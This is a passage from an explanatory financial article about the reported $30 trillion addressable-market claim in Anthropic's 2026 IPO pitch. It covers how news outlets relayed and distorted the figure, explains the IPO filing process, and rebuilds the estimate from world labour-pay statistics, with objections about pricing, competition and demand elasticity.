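# Anthropic's $30 trillion addressable-market claim to IPO investors

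## Establishing what Anthropic was reported to be telling investors

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of large language models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software. In August 2026 the company was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. On 25 August The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell IPO investors that its "total addressable market" exceeded $30 trillion a year. That is close to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, the value that all production in the country adds in a year.

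Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put enterprise customers at roughly 80% of revenue and counted more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million. Many enterprise customers connect their own programs to Claude and pay by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, so their bills grow as they give the models longer jobs. In February, Claude Code, a programming tool that both individuals and companies pay for, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Morningstar's interviewee called this income repeatable "but not necessarily contractual," meaning that customers tend to come back but many have not committed to doing so.

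### Market size, run rate, forecast and valuation

Four dollar figures circulated around the IPO, and much of the confusion about the $30 trillion comes from mistaking one for another. A hypothetical example of a company shows how they differ.

Suppose a firm sells tax-filing software in a country with 10 million households, each of which would pay $50 a year for it. The firm's total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every sale in the market it says it serves, here $500 million. In June it sells $1 million of software. Its run-rate revenue is that month's sales multiplied by 12, or $12 million, although the firm may have taken in only $7 million over the past twelve months, and a bad July would lower the run rate. Its managers expect sales of $40 million in 2028, which is a revenue forecast. The captured share is the forecast divided by the TAM, or 8%.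 The firm has 20 million shares and investors will pay $10 for each, so its valuation, the value of all its shares at that price, is $200 million.

Now the managers announce that their real competitors are accountants, to whom the same households pay $3 billion a year. This raises the TAM to $3.5 billion. The firm's run rate is still $12 million, and its forecast need not change. If it doesn't, the captured share drops to about 1%. Whether the valuation changes depends on whether investors believe the firm can compete with accountants.

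Anthropic's own figures that August were just as far apart. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, put the company's run-rate revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July, which implies monthly sales of about $5.4 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* reported actual revenue of $11.6 billion for the whole second quarter and a target valuation near $2 trillion. The 2028 revenue forecast comes from Wang's Reuters story of 14 August, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*.

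| Quantity | Invented tax-software firm | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total addressable market | $500 million a year | More than $30 trillion a year |
| Run-rate revenue | $12 million a year | More than $65 billion a year |
| Revenue forecast | $40 million in 2028 | $190–200 billion in 2028 |
| Valuation | $200 million | About $2 trillion (target) |

The first three rows are annual sales figures, but the last is the company's valuation, so an investor learns very little from comparing it with the TAM.

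### The Journal's article

Every account of the $30 trillion claim in August traces back to one Journal article by Corrie Driebusch, which cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter". Reuters, in *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over US30 trillion*, and The Next Web both relayed its central sentence in nearly the same words: Anthropic was *likely* to tell investors that its potential revenue opportunity was *above* $30 trillion. The Journal was therefore describing something Anthropic had not yet done, and it gave a minimum figure but no maximum.

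The Journal's sources explained the method only by saying that Anthropic was looking at the full scope of work that AI models could complete. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web relayed the year the estimate applied to, the countries or occupations it covered, or the price assigned to the work. Without those details, people outside the company could only guess at the calculation.

Driebusch was sceptical of the figure in her article. She compared it with the $2.4 trillion that the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, took in over the previous year, and with the $28.5 trillion market that the rocket company SpaceX had claimed in May before its own IPO. PYMNTS, in *Anthropic Readies Over $30 Trillion Revenue Forecast for Investors*, quoted her remark that such estimates have always involved "a bit of guesswork" and repeated her warning that they get even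 vaguer when they depend on how fast AI changes whole industries.

Other outlets then added material that readers could easily mistake for part of the original report. The most important addition concerns labour. The Next Web inferred that the method "counts human labour rather than software spending". Nolan, writing in Fortune, went further and described a TAM equal to the value of all the human work that Anthropic's systems could replace in fields such as law, accounting and engineering. She attributed that reading to Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC. His reading is sensible, and hard to avoid once "work" is being counted, but the Journal's sources seem to have said nothing about wages. A company could price the same work at what customers would pay a machine to do it, which might be far less than the wages.

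Reuters added a motive for the claim, explaining that a large TAM would justify Anthropic's valuation and its heavy spending on infrastructure, guide its choice of products and frame its rivalry with OpenAI and Google. Reuters credited the Journal for the point about the scope of work but not for these reasons. Two days later, *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market* (Chang, 2026) presented some of the same reasoning as an argument Anthropic was expected to make. The story opened by citing "people familiar with the matter" without mentioning the Journal, which could lead readers to think that a second newsroom had confirmed the number. The other outlets credited the Journal openly, so their coverage shows that the story spread widely but isn't further evidence that it was right.

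### From a market to a forecast

The Journal's phrase, "potential revenue opportunity", was easy to distort by shortening it. Without "opportunity", it becomes "potential revenue", and if a writer drops "potential" too, Anthropic seems to expect $30 trillion in sales.

Gizmodo's headline was *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue of Basically the Entire US GDP*. The article is more careful at first, explaining that the $30 trillion figure is a total addressable market (TAM), "basically every available dollar within a given category", and that reaching it would take a complete monopoly. It is less careful when it says Anthropic "believes it could 12x" the revenue of the listed American technology sector, and when it later calls the number a projection. It also correctly calculates that $200 billion is 0.67% of $30 trillion, but wrongly says Anthropic would hold that share by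 the time it went public. The $200 billion figure is for 2028.

Gizmodo put American GDP at $32.4 trillion and joked that Anthropic did not expect to overtake the country's "revenue". This comparison is also flawed, because GDP does not measure total revenue. If a mill sells a baker flour for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, their revenue totals $4, but the bread adds only $3 to GDP because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. The comparison still gives a fair sense of the claim's size. Fortune made the same comparison, apparently independently of the Journal.

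Fortune's headline kept the term "total addressable market" in quotation marks, and Nolan explicitly told readers that a TAM is not a forecast of imminent sales. But she also described such estimates as "worth roughly 40% of the entire US equity market". This compares a year of hypothetical sales with the total value of American companies' shares, a milder form of the confusion between market and valuation. The Next Web's headline stayed closest to the Journal, using "expected to pitch" to convey the uncertainty and "market opportunity" to describe the quantity.

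Some outlets that repeated the story described the addressable market as a revenue forecast. PYMNTS used the phrase "Revenue Forecast" in its headline and wrote that Anthropic "anticipates" the money, although it defined a TAM correctly a few paragraphs later. The Russian business agency ПРАЙМ (2026), under a headline beginning *WSJ*, also said that Anthropic was preparing a forecast of yearly revenue. The body of it-daily's *$30 Trillion Market Potential* called the figure a forecast too, and said that Anthropic "is presenting" it, as if the presentation were already under way. The Australian trade site ChannelNews ran a grand headline, *Anthropic Bets Big on AI With $30 Trillion Revenue Opportunity*, but described the number as an estimate of the revenue available in a market.

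The forecast in PYMNTS's headline was at least 150 times larger than the one Wang reported Anthropic had made. Someone who read only that headline would think the company's expectations were wildly unrealistic, and some of the mockery that week was aimed at a claim nobody had reported. Other mockery didn't depend on this error. *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy*, by the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026), was published the same day, and someone can understand what a total addressable market is and still think this one absurd.

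### What Anthropic said

Anthropic did not comment publicly on the $30 trillion figure. Reuters, PYMNTS and Benzinga (*Anthropic Wants to Go Bigger Than SpaceX*, 2026) asked for comment and got no reply in time for publication. The Next Web noted that the company had not published the figure. In August, the claim rested on unnamed people's account of what Anthropic intended to say, and no document or named executive supported it.

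Those people also told the Journal that Anthropic was still discussing its plans and that the numbers could change. The Next Web and Benzinga repeated this warning, but Reuters, Fortune, Gizmodo and PYMNTS left it out, which made a provisional figure look settled.

The Next Web, following the Journal, expected Anthropic to publish its financial documents within weeks and to list in September or early October. A few days earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it* (2026), had reported that the public filing could come as soon as the end of August. Anthropic did not file until 26 October. The $2 trillion valuation target also fell. Morrow and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*, reported in November that the company's price range implied at most $1.4 trillion. The sources may have been right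 about what Anthropic intended in August, but their $30 trillion figure deserves the same caution as their dates.

### Why the number surfaced through unnamed sources

A company that lists its shares in the United States spends months talking to regulators and large investors before the public sees anything. It first drafts a registration statement, called an S-1, for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The S-1 includes the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks to potential investors. The SEC accepts the draft confidentially, so its staff's questions and the company's revisions stay private at this stage.

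Anthropic (2026) announced this step on 1 June in a notice of two short paragraphs. The submission gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review, but the company had not yet set a price or a number of shares. It issued the notice under Rule 135 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets a company announce a planned offering if the notice contains only certain basic facts. An estimate of market size is not one of them. The law also restricts what a company may say to promote its shares before it files publicly. Anthropic therefore had reason not to answer in August whether or not its presentation included a $30 trillion slide, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

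Since 2019, the SEC's Rule 163B has allowed any company planning an offering to "test the waters" by meeting certain institutions, before or after it files, to find out whether they might buy. This early access is open to big professional investors, such as funds that own at least $100 million of securities, and to some smaller institutions, but not to ordinary individuals. The company does not have to file its presentation with the SEC, although SEC staff may ask for a copy.

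In mid-July, *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that banks were booking meetings between Anthropic's executives and prospective investors. *Anthropic IPO Countdown Begins...Investor Meetings Start* (Financial News, 2026) identified these as test-the-waters meetings. By 13 August they were under way but had not yet touched on valuation, according to *Anthropic Has Filed For An IPO* (International Business Times, 2026). The Journal's article, published twelve days later, uses the future tense, which suggests that Anthropic was still preparing the market estimate and had not yet shown it to these investors.

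The public stage of the IPO began when Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) noted that the filing did not include the amount Anthropic wanted to raise. A company that has filed confidentially must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of presentations in which executives and bankers pitch the shares and collect orders. Anthropic set its price range, $70 to $78 a share, on 10 November, 15 days after publishing the S-1. The remaining step was pricing, when the company and its banks use those orders to set a single share price, usually the night before trading starts.

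Between June and late October, hundreds of people could have known Anthropic's figures while the company could say little about them in public, and the figures leaked. Two of Wang's sources disclosed the 2028 forecast. *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* (Weinberg) reported that Anthropic gave its latest results at a private investor meeting in San Francisco in October. *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) described critics scrutinizing quarterly revenue that the Journal had obtained before any public filing. The $30 trillion figure also leaked, without the definitions and footnotes that a prospectus would normally include. People outside those meetings had no document to check for it until 26 October.

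## Rebuilding the $30 trillion figure

Readers have only the principle of counting work to go on, so they have to use public statistics to reconstruct how Anthropic might have reached $30 trillion. A reconstruction can show which assumptions lead to a number of that size, but not whether Anthropic made them.

Analysts commonly size a market in one of two ways. The spending method adds up what customers now pay for a category of product. The labour-value method estimates the value of the work a product could do and treats that value as potential spending. For Anthropic, the two estimates can differ by a factor of about 100.

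### What customers spend now

The narrowest sensible category for Anthropic is AI products and services: chatbot subscriptions, access to models by the token, and software built on top of them. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his detailed company valuations, put current revenue from all such products at about $250 billion. His total draws on annualised figures that the leading companies have leaked, so it is closer to a run rate than to a year's sales. Totals like this can also count the same dollar twice, because a firm that sells a coding assistant built on Claude passes part of its revenue on to Anthropic, and both companies report that money as revenue.

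Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July was about a quarter of Damodaran's $250 billion figure for the market, although his figure dates from early November. That market would have to grow 120-fold to reach $30 trillion.

The research firm Gartner forecast early in 2026 that the world would spend about $1.4 trillion on software that year, and about $6 trillion on all information technology, including phones, data centres and telecoms. Even the larger amount is a fifth of $30 trillion, so Anthropic's figure can't be a measure of current technology spending.

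The great strength of the spending method is that it counts only money people have already spent, but this makes it poor at sizing the market for something new. In autumn 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, an analyst using it would have found almost no market for AI chatbots. A company whose product does things software never did before has a fair reason to look for another method.

### Reconstructing the figure from pay

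The labour-value method starts from what employers already pay people to do the work. If a model could do the same work, that pay is a rough guide to what the work is worth to employers. Brunicki takes this view, telling Nolan that the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output."

US GDP is $32.5 trillion, according to Nolan's article. The labour share is the part of GDP that workers receive as wages, benefits and self-employment income. Employees' wages and benefits have lately made up a little over half of GDP in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts. Adding an allowance for the self-employed raises the share to roughly 56%, though economists disagree about how much of self-employed people's income is pay and how much is profit.

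US GDP × US labour share = $32.5 trillion × 0.56 ≈ $18.2 trillion

If workers received 60% of GDP, a generous estimate, their pay would total $19.5 trillion. For American pay to reach $30 trillion, workers would have to receive 92% of GDP, leaving 8% for profits, rent, interest, taxes on production and depreciation. Even the $18.2 trillion includes the pay of roofers, nurses and bus drivers, most of whose work a language model can't do.

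*A value investor's framework for AI*, Australian fund manager Roger Montgomery's summary of Damodaran's work, puts total US employee compensation lower, at about $13 trillion. That is close to the official total for wages and salaries alone, so Damodaran may have left out benefits such as employers' contributions to health insurance. His figure equals only 43% of the $30 trillion claim.

US pay alone therefore falls well short. Either the $30 trillion includes work done in other countries, or it includes something besides pay.

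The same calculation for the world uses Nolan's GDP figure of $120 trillion. The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated the world labour share at 52.4% in 2024, including the earnings of the self-employed.

World GDP × world labour share = $120 trillion × 0.524 ≈ $62.9 trillion

World GDP is $120 trillion when each country's output is converted into dollars at market exchange rates. At those rates, an hour of accountancy in India counts for much less than the same hour in New York. Economists comparing living standards adjust for lower local prices, which gives a far larger figure. Market rates are right for this estimate because a software company collects what customers actually pay.

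A $30 trillion market would equal about 48% of what all the world's workers earn, so an estimate could exclude many jobs and still reach that figure.

### From all pay to knowledge work

The fields Brunicki had in mind, such as law and accounting, are knowledge work, which people do mainly by handling information. Statistical agencies don't publish a total for knowledge work, so an analyst has to decide which occupations to count. Managers and programmers clearly belong, but a nurse who spends half the day writing notes is harder to classify.

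Damodaran's estimate, as Roger Montgomery reports it, is that high-income knowledge workers receive roughly half of all pay in the United States. Half of the American total is $9.1 trillion, less than a third of what Anthropic was reported to be claiming. Half of the world total is another matter:

World pay × knowledge-work share = $62.9 trillion × 0.5 ≈ $31.4 trillion

This is the simplest route to a number "above $30 trillion", and it fits the principle the Journal's sources described. However, it relies on the one-half figure, which is a rough estimate for a single rich country. Across the world, a much larger proportion of people farm, build, cook and trade in markets, which suggests a lower figure. But these people earn little in dollar terms, so their share of total pay is smaller than their share of the workforce. The ILO estimated in 2019 that the best-paid tenth of the world's workers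 received nearly half of all pay. That group includes many people who don't do knowledge work and leaves out many clerks who do, but the estimate makes one-half believable.

The total falls to $25.2 trillion if the true share is 40% and rises to $37.7 trillion if it is 60%. An analyst who wanted to reach $30 trillion could do so by choosing which occupations to include, and each choice could look reasonable on its own.

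An analyst could also value work by its output, which employers generally sell for more than they pay their staff. If knowledge workers account for half of the world's GDP as well as half of its pay, their output is worth $60 trillion. Using output instead of pay is enough to nearly double the estimate. This choice may matter for the October filing, because *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described the filing's $40 trillion market as tied to the economic value of knowledge workers' output.

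### Changing the share of tasks AI can do

The $31.4 trillion assumes that AI can do everything knowledge workers do. Dropping that assumption adds one more factor to the reconstruction:

Market = world GDP × labour share × knowledge-work share × share of tasks AI can do

The table shows the result in trillions of dollars a year, with world pay fixed at $62.9 trillion. For simplicity, it assigns an equal share of a worker's pay to each task. The bottom row is not limited to knowledge work.

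| Part of world pay counted | AI does 100% of tasks | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.2 | 20.1 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 31.4 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 37.7 | 30.2 | 18.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| All pay | 62.9 | 50.3 | 31.4 | 15.7 | 6.3 |

The total reaches $30 trillion only if the two percentages multiply to at least 48%. AI would have to do nearly all of the world's knowledge work, or about half of all work, including manual jobs.

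The right share of tasks depends on whether one counts what AI could do or what people use it for. The Daily AI Digest, a newsletter, cites a "theoretical" ceiling of more than 80% from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's continuing study of how people use Claude. Applying 80% to the middle row gives $25.2 trillion, close to but below the reported figure. The date of the estimate could explain the difference. If world pay grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, $25.2 trillion becomes $30 trillion in about four years. In August, nobody outside the company knew which year Anthropic had chosen.

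Observed use is much lower. *From Worker to Thinker*, an essay on a personal site, reproduces charts from a 2026 Anthropic study that compares the two measures by type of job. Computer programmers rank highest of all occupations, with AI use covering 75% of their work, but in most fields use is far below what the models could theoretically do. The essay predicts that this gap will close, whereas a TAM based on theoretical capability treats it as already closed.

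Time savings offer another way to check the number. IDC (2026), a technology research firm, estimated that AI can cut the time for routine coding and documentation by up to 70%, while testing and software architecture still need people, assisted by AI. A developer who spends half her week on the routine work would therefore save up to 35% of her week. If every knowledge worker saved 35%, the middle row would give $11 trillion. IDC also found that routine tasks fell from 60–65% of employment in 1960 to 40–45% by 2020, and it projects about 30% by 2031. If that trend continues, AI would have to handle a good deal of non-routine work to justify the larger figures.

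Google's data on workplace use suggest that in mid-2026 most people used AI as an assistant and were only beginning to hand over non-routine work in full. According to the report quoted in Wolf Street's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026), non-routine cognitive tasks, such as designing something or testing a hypothesis, make up about 35% of professional tasks in the economy but almost 65% of work-related AI use. Users tried to have the AI do the whole job in fewer than 10% of conversations about such tasks. Most wanted a partial draft, a review, ideas or information. These percentages count conversations rather than hours or dollars, so they can't go directly into the formula.

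The size of the market depends on whether AI assists workers or replaces them. Business Today's *AI's trillion dollar disruption* (2026) reports investor Howard Marks's argument that a tool that makes a worker 20% more productive is worth only a fraction of the worker's salary, while a system that completes the whole task replaces the worker. For someone paid $100,000 a year, the tool adds about $20,000 of work, and the employer will want to keep some of that value. A 20% gain across $31.4 trillion of knowledge-work pay is worth $6.3 trillion, so reaching the full $31.4 trillion would require AI to replace the workers.

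The table also assumes that AI costs exactly as much as the people it replaces. If it cost a tenth of their wages, every entry would shrink tenfold and the middle row would start at $3.1 trillion. Whether any seller could charge close to wages is a separate dispute, but the price affects the total at least as much as the share of tasks does.

Axios' *AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds* (2025) reported a narrower estimate of the value of replacing labour, made by Morgan Stanley. The bank calculated that full adoption of AI could save the large American companies in the S&P 500 $920 billion a year, after the cost of putting it in place. That is about a thirtieth of Anthropic's reported figure, even though the bank assumed AI could do a great deal. The saving equals more than 40% of what those companies spend on pay, and the same percentage of world pay would be over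 $25 trillion. The bank's estimate is much smaller mainly because it covers a few hundred companies instead of every employer in the world. It also measures only what customers would save after paying for the AI.

*The Economics of AI Scale*, by the bond manager PIMCO, calculates that if AI moved $1.2 trillion a year from American workers' pay to the owners of capital, labour's share of national income would fall by 4 percentage points. PIMCO compares this with the 5 points that labour lost between 2000 and 2010, when much of US manufacturing moved abroad. The American part of the reconstruction, $9.1 trillion, is more than seven times as large as the shift in PIMCO's calculation.

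### What the comparison with GDP shows

Most readers saw the $30 trillion figure compared with American GDP. In a post that Nolan quoted, Fred Hickey, the editor of an investment newsletter, thought the comparison was enough to show the claim's "absurdity". *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post from July, had already relayed a similar comparison for SpaceX, whose $22.7 trillion market for business uses of AI equaled about 70% of US output.

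A TAM can include customers anywhere, so world GDP is a better comparison than US GDP. The $30 trillion figure is about a quarter of world GDP, which is still enormous but no longer seems contradictory.

GDP also leaves out what businesses buy from one another and use up in production, such as a baker's flour, while a TAM counts all sales. The closest official measure of total sales is gross output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates it by adding up what every industry produces without subtracting those purchases. US gross output has lately been about 1.75 times GDP, which would make it roughly $57 trillion at GDP's current level. The $30 trillion figure is a little over half of that.

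If Anthropic built its number from pay, though, this second difference mostly disappears. Pay is part of value added, so $30 trillion of pay can be compared with GDP without double counting. Hickey's comparison with US GDP would be decisive only if the market were confined to the United States, and total American pay suggests that it isn't. A better objection is that $30 trillion is nearly half of what everyone in the world earns.

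The Journal's other comparison, with the $2.4 trillion revenue of the technology companies in the S&P 1500, avoids both problems because it compares revenue with revenue and many of those companies sell worldwide. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic's reported market is more than 12 times that revenue.

That ratio is probably somewhat too high for the American technology business as a whole. The index's standard sectors place Amazon with retailers, and Alphabet and Meta with media and telecoms companies, so a count of "technology" companies is likely to leave out all three. Together they had revenue of about $1.3 trillion in 2025. Including them would lower the ratio to about 8, and adding foreign companies such as Samsung would lower it further, but no such adjustment brings it close to 1. Technology companies' revenue has mostly come from selling tools to people who then do the work,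 while Anthropic's figure seems to be based on what those people are paid.

### Damodaran's estimate of the AI market

Damodaran estimated his own range for the AI market in August, before the Journal's article was published. His slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), call the bankers' $22 trillion estimate for xAI, SpaceX's AI business, "more hallucination than estimate" and later describe it as fiction. But he accepted that market size was the right starting point, and he used a version of the labour-value method himself.

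Damodaran started from companies' costs instead of GDP. In Roger Montgomery's account, the world's listed companies had about $65 trillion of operating costs in 2025. Much of that goes on things AI can't replace, such as rubber and wheat, so Damodaran concentrated on labour costs. Compared with a total of world pay, the $65 trillion leaves out governments, private firms and the self-employed, but it includes materials and counts some spending twice, because one listed company's costs are often another's sales.

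The result then depends mostly on whether AI remains a tool or replaces workers. If it remains a tool, AI companies would earn a small fraction of what businesses spend on labour. Damodaran also considered which workers AI would reach, with the most expensive models aimed at highly paid knowledge workers, and which industries would adopt it. Software and financial services, where he expects AI to spread fastest, account for less than 20% of listed companies' operating costs. That is at most $13 trillion, including costs other than pay. He expects most of the money to come from the United States, Europe and China.

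His scenarios run from under $1 trillion a year, if AI becomes a basic productivity tool in a few industries, to over $10 trillion, if it replaces workers broadly worldwide. He gave no upper limit, but he dismissed $22 trillion as fiction, so the highest figure he would believe must be lower. In the reconstruction from world pay, $10 trillion corresponds to AI doing about a third of all knowledge work at full wages, or all of it at a third of the wages.

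Even the high scenario alarms Damodaran. The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder* reports his view that if AI replaces whole jobs as promised, "half of white-collar workers" would lose theirs. He calls this the "AI fever dream". For the market to exceed $30 trillion, AI would have to replace more jobs than that, prices would have to be higher, or the work would have to be defined more broadly.

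Damodaran also checked his range by working out how much revenue share prices already required. He put the combined value of all companies that sell AI products at $5 trillion, which he thought conservative, and assumed a 20% operating margin for the industry. To justify that valuation, the industry would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue if the market takes ten years to mature, and more than $8 trillion if it takes fifteen. Share prices in August therefore required revenue in the upper part of his range, but not $30 trillion.

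The range is wide because the technology is young, and he acknowledged this, saying that anyone with real conviction about how AI will turn out is "either ignorant or arrogant". The range also depends on judgements that other analysts could make differently. Its advantage over the August figure is that he stated those judgements, so a reader who thinks AI will spread quickly beyond software and finance knows which input to change.

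In October, he argued in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026) that an AI company's value depends on how big the market becomes and how much of it the company wins. *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that he estimated Anthropic's 2036 revenue at about $1 trillion in the likely case, $1.5 trillion at best and $200 billion at worst. The likely case would be about 3% of a $30 trillion market but 10% of a $10 trillion one. In his lowest scenario, where AI is only a basic productivity tool, the entire market would be too small to produce $1 trillion in revenue.

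## Testing the main objections and the replies

### Hickey's comparison with GDP

Fred Hickey's comparison with US GDP is a weak objection because Anthropic sells worldwide. India is Claude's second-largest market, according to *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* (Sahoo, 2026).

Still, a quarter of world GDP is an extreme share for one industry. The world spends about a tenth of its GDP on health care, roughly $12 trillion at today's level, and AI companies would have to collect two and a half times that much. But to show that the claim is wrong, a critic has to explain why the money wouldn't pass from workers to AI companies.

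### Who keeps the savings

The Next Web came closer to such an explanation when it wrote that the whole argument was about the difference between what a total addressable market measures and what a company collects. An employer may value a piece of work at $100 and still pay an AI company far less to do it.

In May, before the Journal's article, Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) made the opposite case, arguing that analysts who compared AI with the $1 trillion software market were measuring the wrong thing. When a bank uses Claude to examine a company it may buy, or a hospital uses it to process insurance claims, the alternative is a team of professionals, not another software licence. Trefis concluded that Anthropic "is pricing into that labor pool, not the IT budget."

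This explains well why customers might pay more for AI than for ordinary software, but the professionals' wages are only the most a customer would pay. Trefis also cited an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in productivity, and the top of that range is about a seventh of $30 trillion.

Suppose a company pays an accountant $100 in wages to reconcile a set of accounts. An AI seller can do the same job with $10 of computing bought from a cloud company. How the company and the seller split the $90 difference depends on the price the seller charges.

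If only one company sells such an AI, it can charge just under $100, because the customer's only alternative is the accountant. If many companies sell equally good AI, they can undercut each other to win customers until the price is close to the $10 computing cost. The table shows how the original $100 is divided in these two cases and two others. The $40 prices are invented for illustration.

| Market | Price of the task | Customer saves | AI seller keeps | Cloud and chip suppliers receive |
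|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI seller | $100 | $0 | $90 | $10 |
| A few sellers with different strengths | $40 | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| Many equal sellers | $10 | $90 | $0 | $10 |
| Many equal sellers, one dominant chip maker | $40 | $60 | $0 | $40 |

A TAM based on wages counts $100 in every row, but the AI seller's revenue is the price, which ranges from $100 down to $10. To collect that full amount, the complete monopoly that Gizmodo mentioned would have to win every customer and also keep prices near wages. With many equal sellers, AI would cost a tenth of wages, which would cut the reconstruction's total for knowledge work to $3.1 trillion.

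The price in the third row probably couldn't last. AI companies spend billions of dollars training models before they sell anything, and a price that covers only computing never pays that back. Some sellers would run out of money and leave, and the survivors could raise their prices. The real price is likely to settle somewhere between $10 and $100, but nobody can use the size of the wage bill to predict where.

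Suppliers can take a large part of what customers pay. Sahoo reports an estimate by Stephen Ju, an analyst at the bank UBS, that Anthropic will pay Google alone about $76 billion in 2027. That is more than Anthropic's run rate at the end of July, though its revenue should be much higher in 2027. Marketplaces that sell Claude also take a cut. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, Sahoo explains, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and Amazon's cut as a cost.

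AI prices fell in 2026, as expected under competition. In a September newsletter, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) cites figures from Ramp, a payments company that tracks business spending on AI. The average cost of a million tokens fell 41%, from about $1.15 in March to $0.68. Ramp's head of economics, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that the industry was "very deep into an existing price war".

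Part of the drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, so the price of any particular model may have fallen less. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, since a newer model may use more of them on the same task. Still, AI companies were earning less revenue per token than in the spring.

Economists at Anthropic go further than Kharazian, though only in a model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes competitive markets in which the price of every task equals the cost of doing it. Economists often make this assumption to keep a model simple, and it isn't a prediction about Anthropic's prices. But anyone who accepted it would have to value the accounting task at $10.

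### How much more customers would buy

Revenue can rise even when prices fall. A company that reconciles its accounts once a year for $100 might do it every month if the price fell to $10, spending $120 a year. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Whether spending rises depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity has a constant value *e*, a price cut from $100 to $10 multiplies the quantity by 10 to the power of *e*:

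New spending = $10 × 10^*e*

If prices fall tenfold and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy about 3.2 times as much and spend $32 instead of $100. At an elasticity of 1, they buy ten times as much and still spend $100. At 1.5, they buy almost 32 times as much, and spending rises to $316. A TAM equal to current wages would therefore shrink after a tenfold price cut unless the elasticity is at least 1.

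Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which in their model means that half of each productivity gain goes into doing more of the same task. They acknowledge that estimates fall both below and above 1. At 0.5, a tenfold price cut would shrink the $31.4 trillion of knowledge work to $9.9 trillion, close to Damodaran's high scenario from August.

Anthropic's sales support a higher number. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, cites the company's statement in its October filing that each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. To keep revenue level, customers must buy a third more tasks after a 25% cut and 82% more after a 45% cut. They bought far more than that after Anthropic cut the price of its leading model with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132%.

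Opus 4.5 was better than the model it replaced as well as cheaper, and some customers would have bought more of it at the old price. Many businesses were also trying AI agents for the first time, so part of the growth came from new customers rather than existing ones responding to a discount. By the third quarter of 2026, growth had slowed to about 45%. Armstrong attributes part of the slowdown to competition from OpenAI and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another part came from Anthropic cutting off customers who broke its rules, mostly AI laboratories using Claude's answers to train their own models.

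If costs fall 25% to 45% per release, a task that costs $100 would cost $10 after about four to eight releases. Customers would then have to buy ten times as much of it to keep spending level. They might do so for software, because most companies want many programs they can't afford. But a company files only one tax return a year, whatever the price. A market estimate that covers law and accounting as well as code has to include both kinds of work, and the average elasticity of demand across them could easily be below 1.

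### Customers who build their own models

In the accounting example, the customer's only alternative to buying AI was to pay the accountant, but open models provide another. If a company could run a free model on rented computers and do the task for $15, Anthropic couldn't charge much more than $15 unless Claude did the job better. The option of switching to an open model would hold prices down even for customers who never switched.

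Alex Brunicki accepted that the market was "essentially" the labour market. But he told Nolan in the same interview that Anthropic's share could easily come under pressure as more companies adopted models specialised for their industries and built on cheaper open-source systems.

One of Anthropic's customers, Thomson Reuters, had done this two days earlier, on 24 August, when it announced Thomson, its first large language model (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The company sells legal and tax information to professionals and owns the Reuters news agency. Its AI assistant for lawyers, CoCounsel, is the kind of product through which Anthropic earns revenue from legal work.

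Thomson Reuters put the cost of its language model, Thomson, at $40 million, including staff and computing. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told a press briefing that the final training run cost just $450,000, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). The company started with Qwen 3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It adjusted the model's values and behaviour, trained it further on its own legal, tax and news material, and then taught it to use its research tools. Hundreds of lawyers and tax specialists helped choose what to teach it, wrote example answers and compared its work with that of rival models without knowing which was which.

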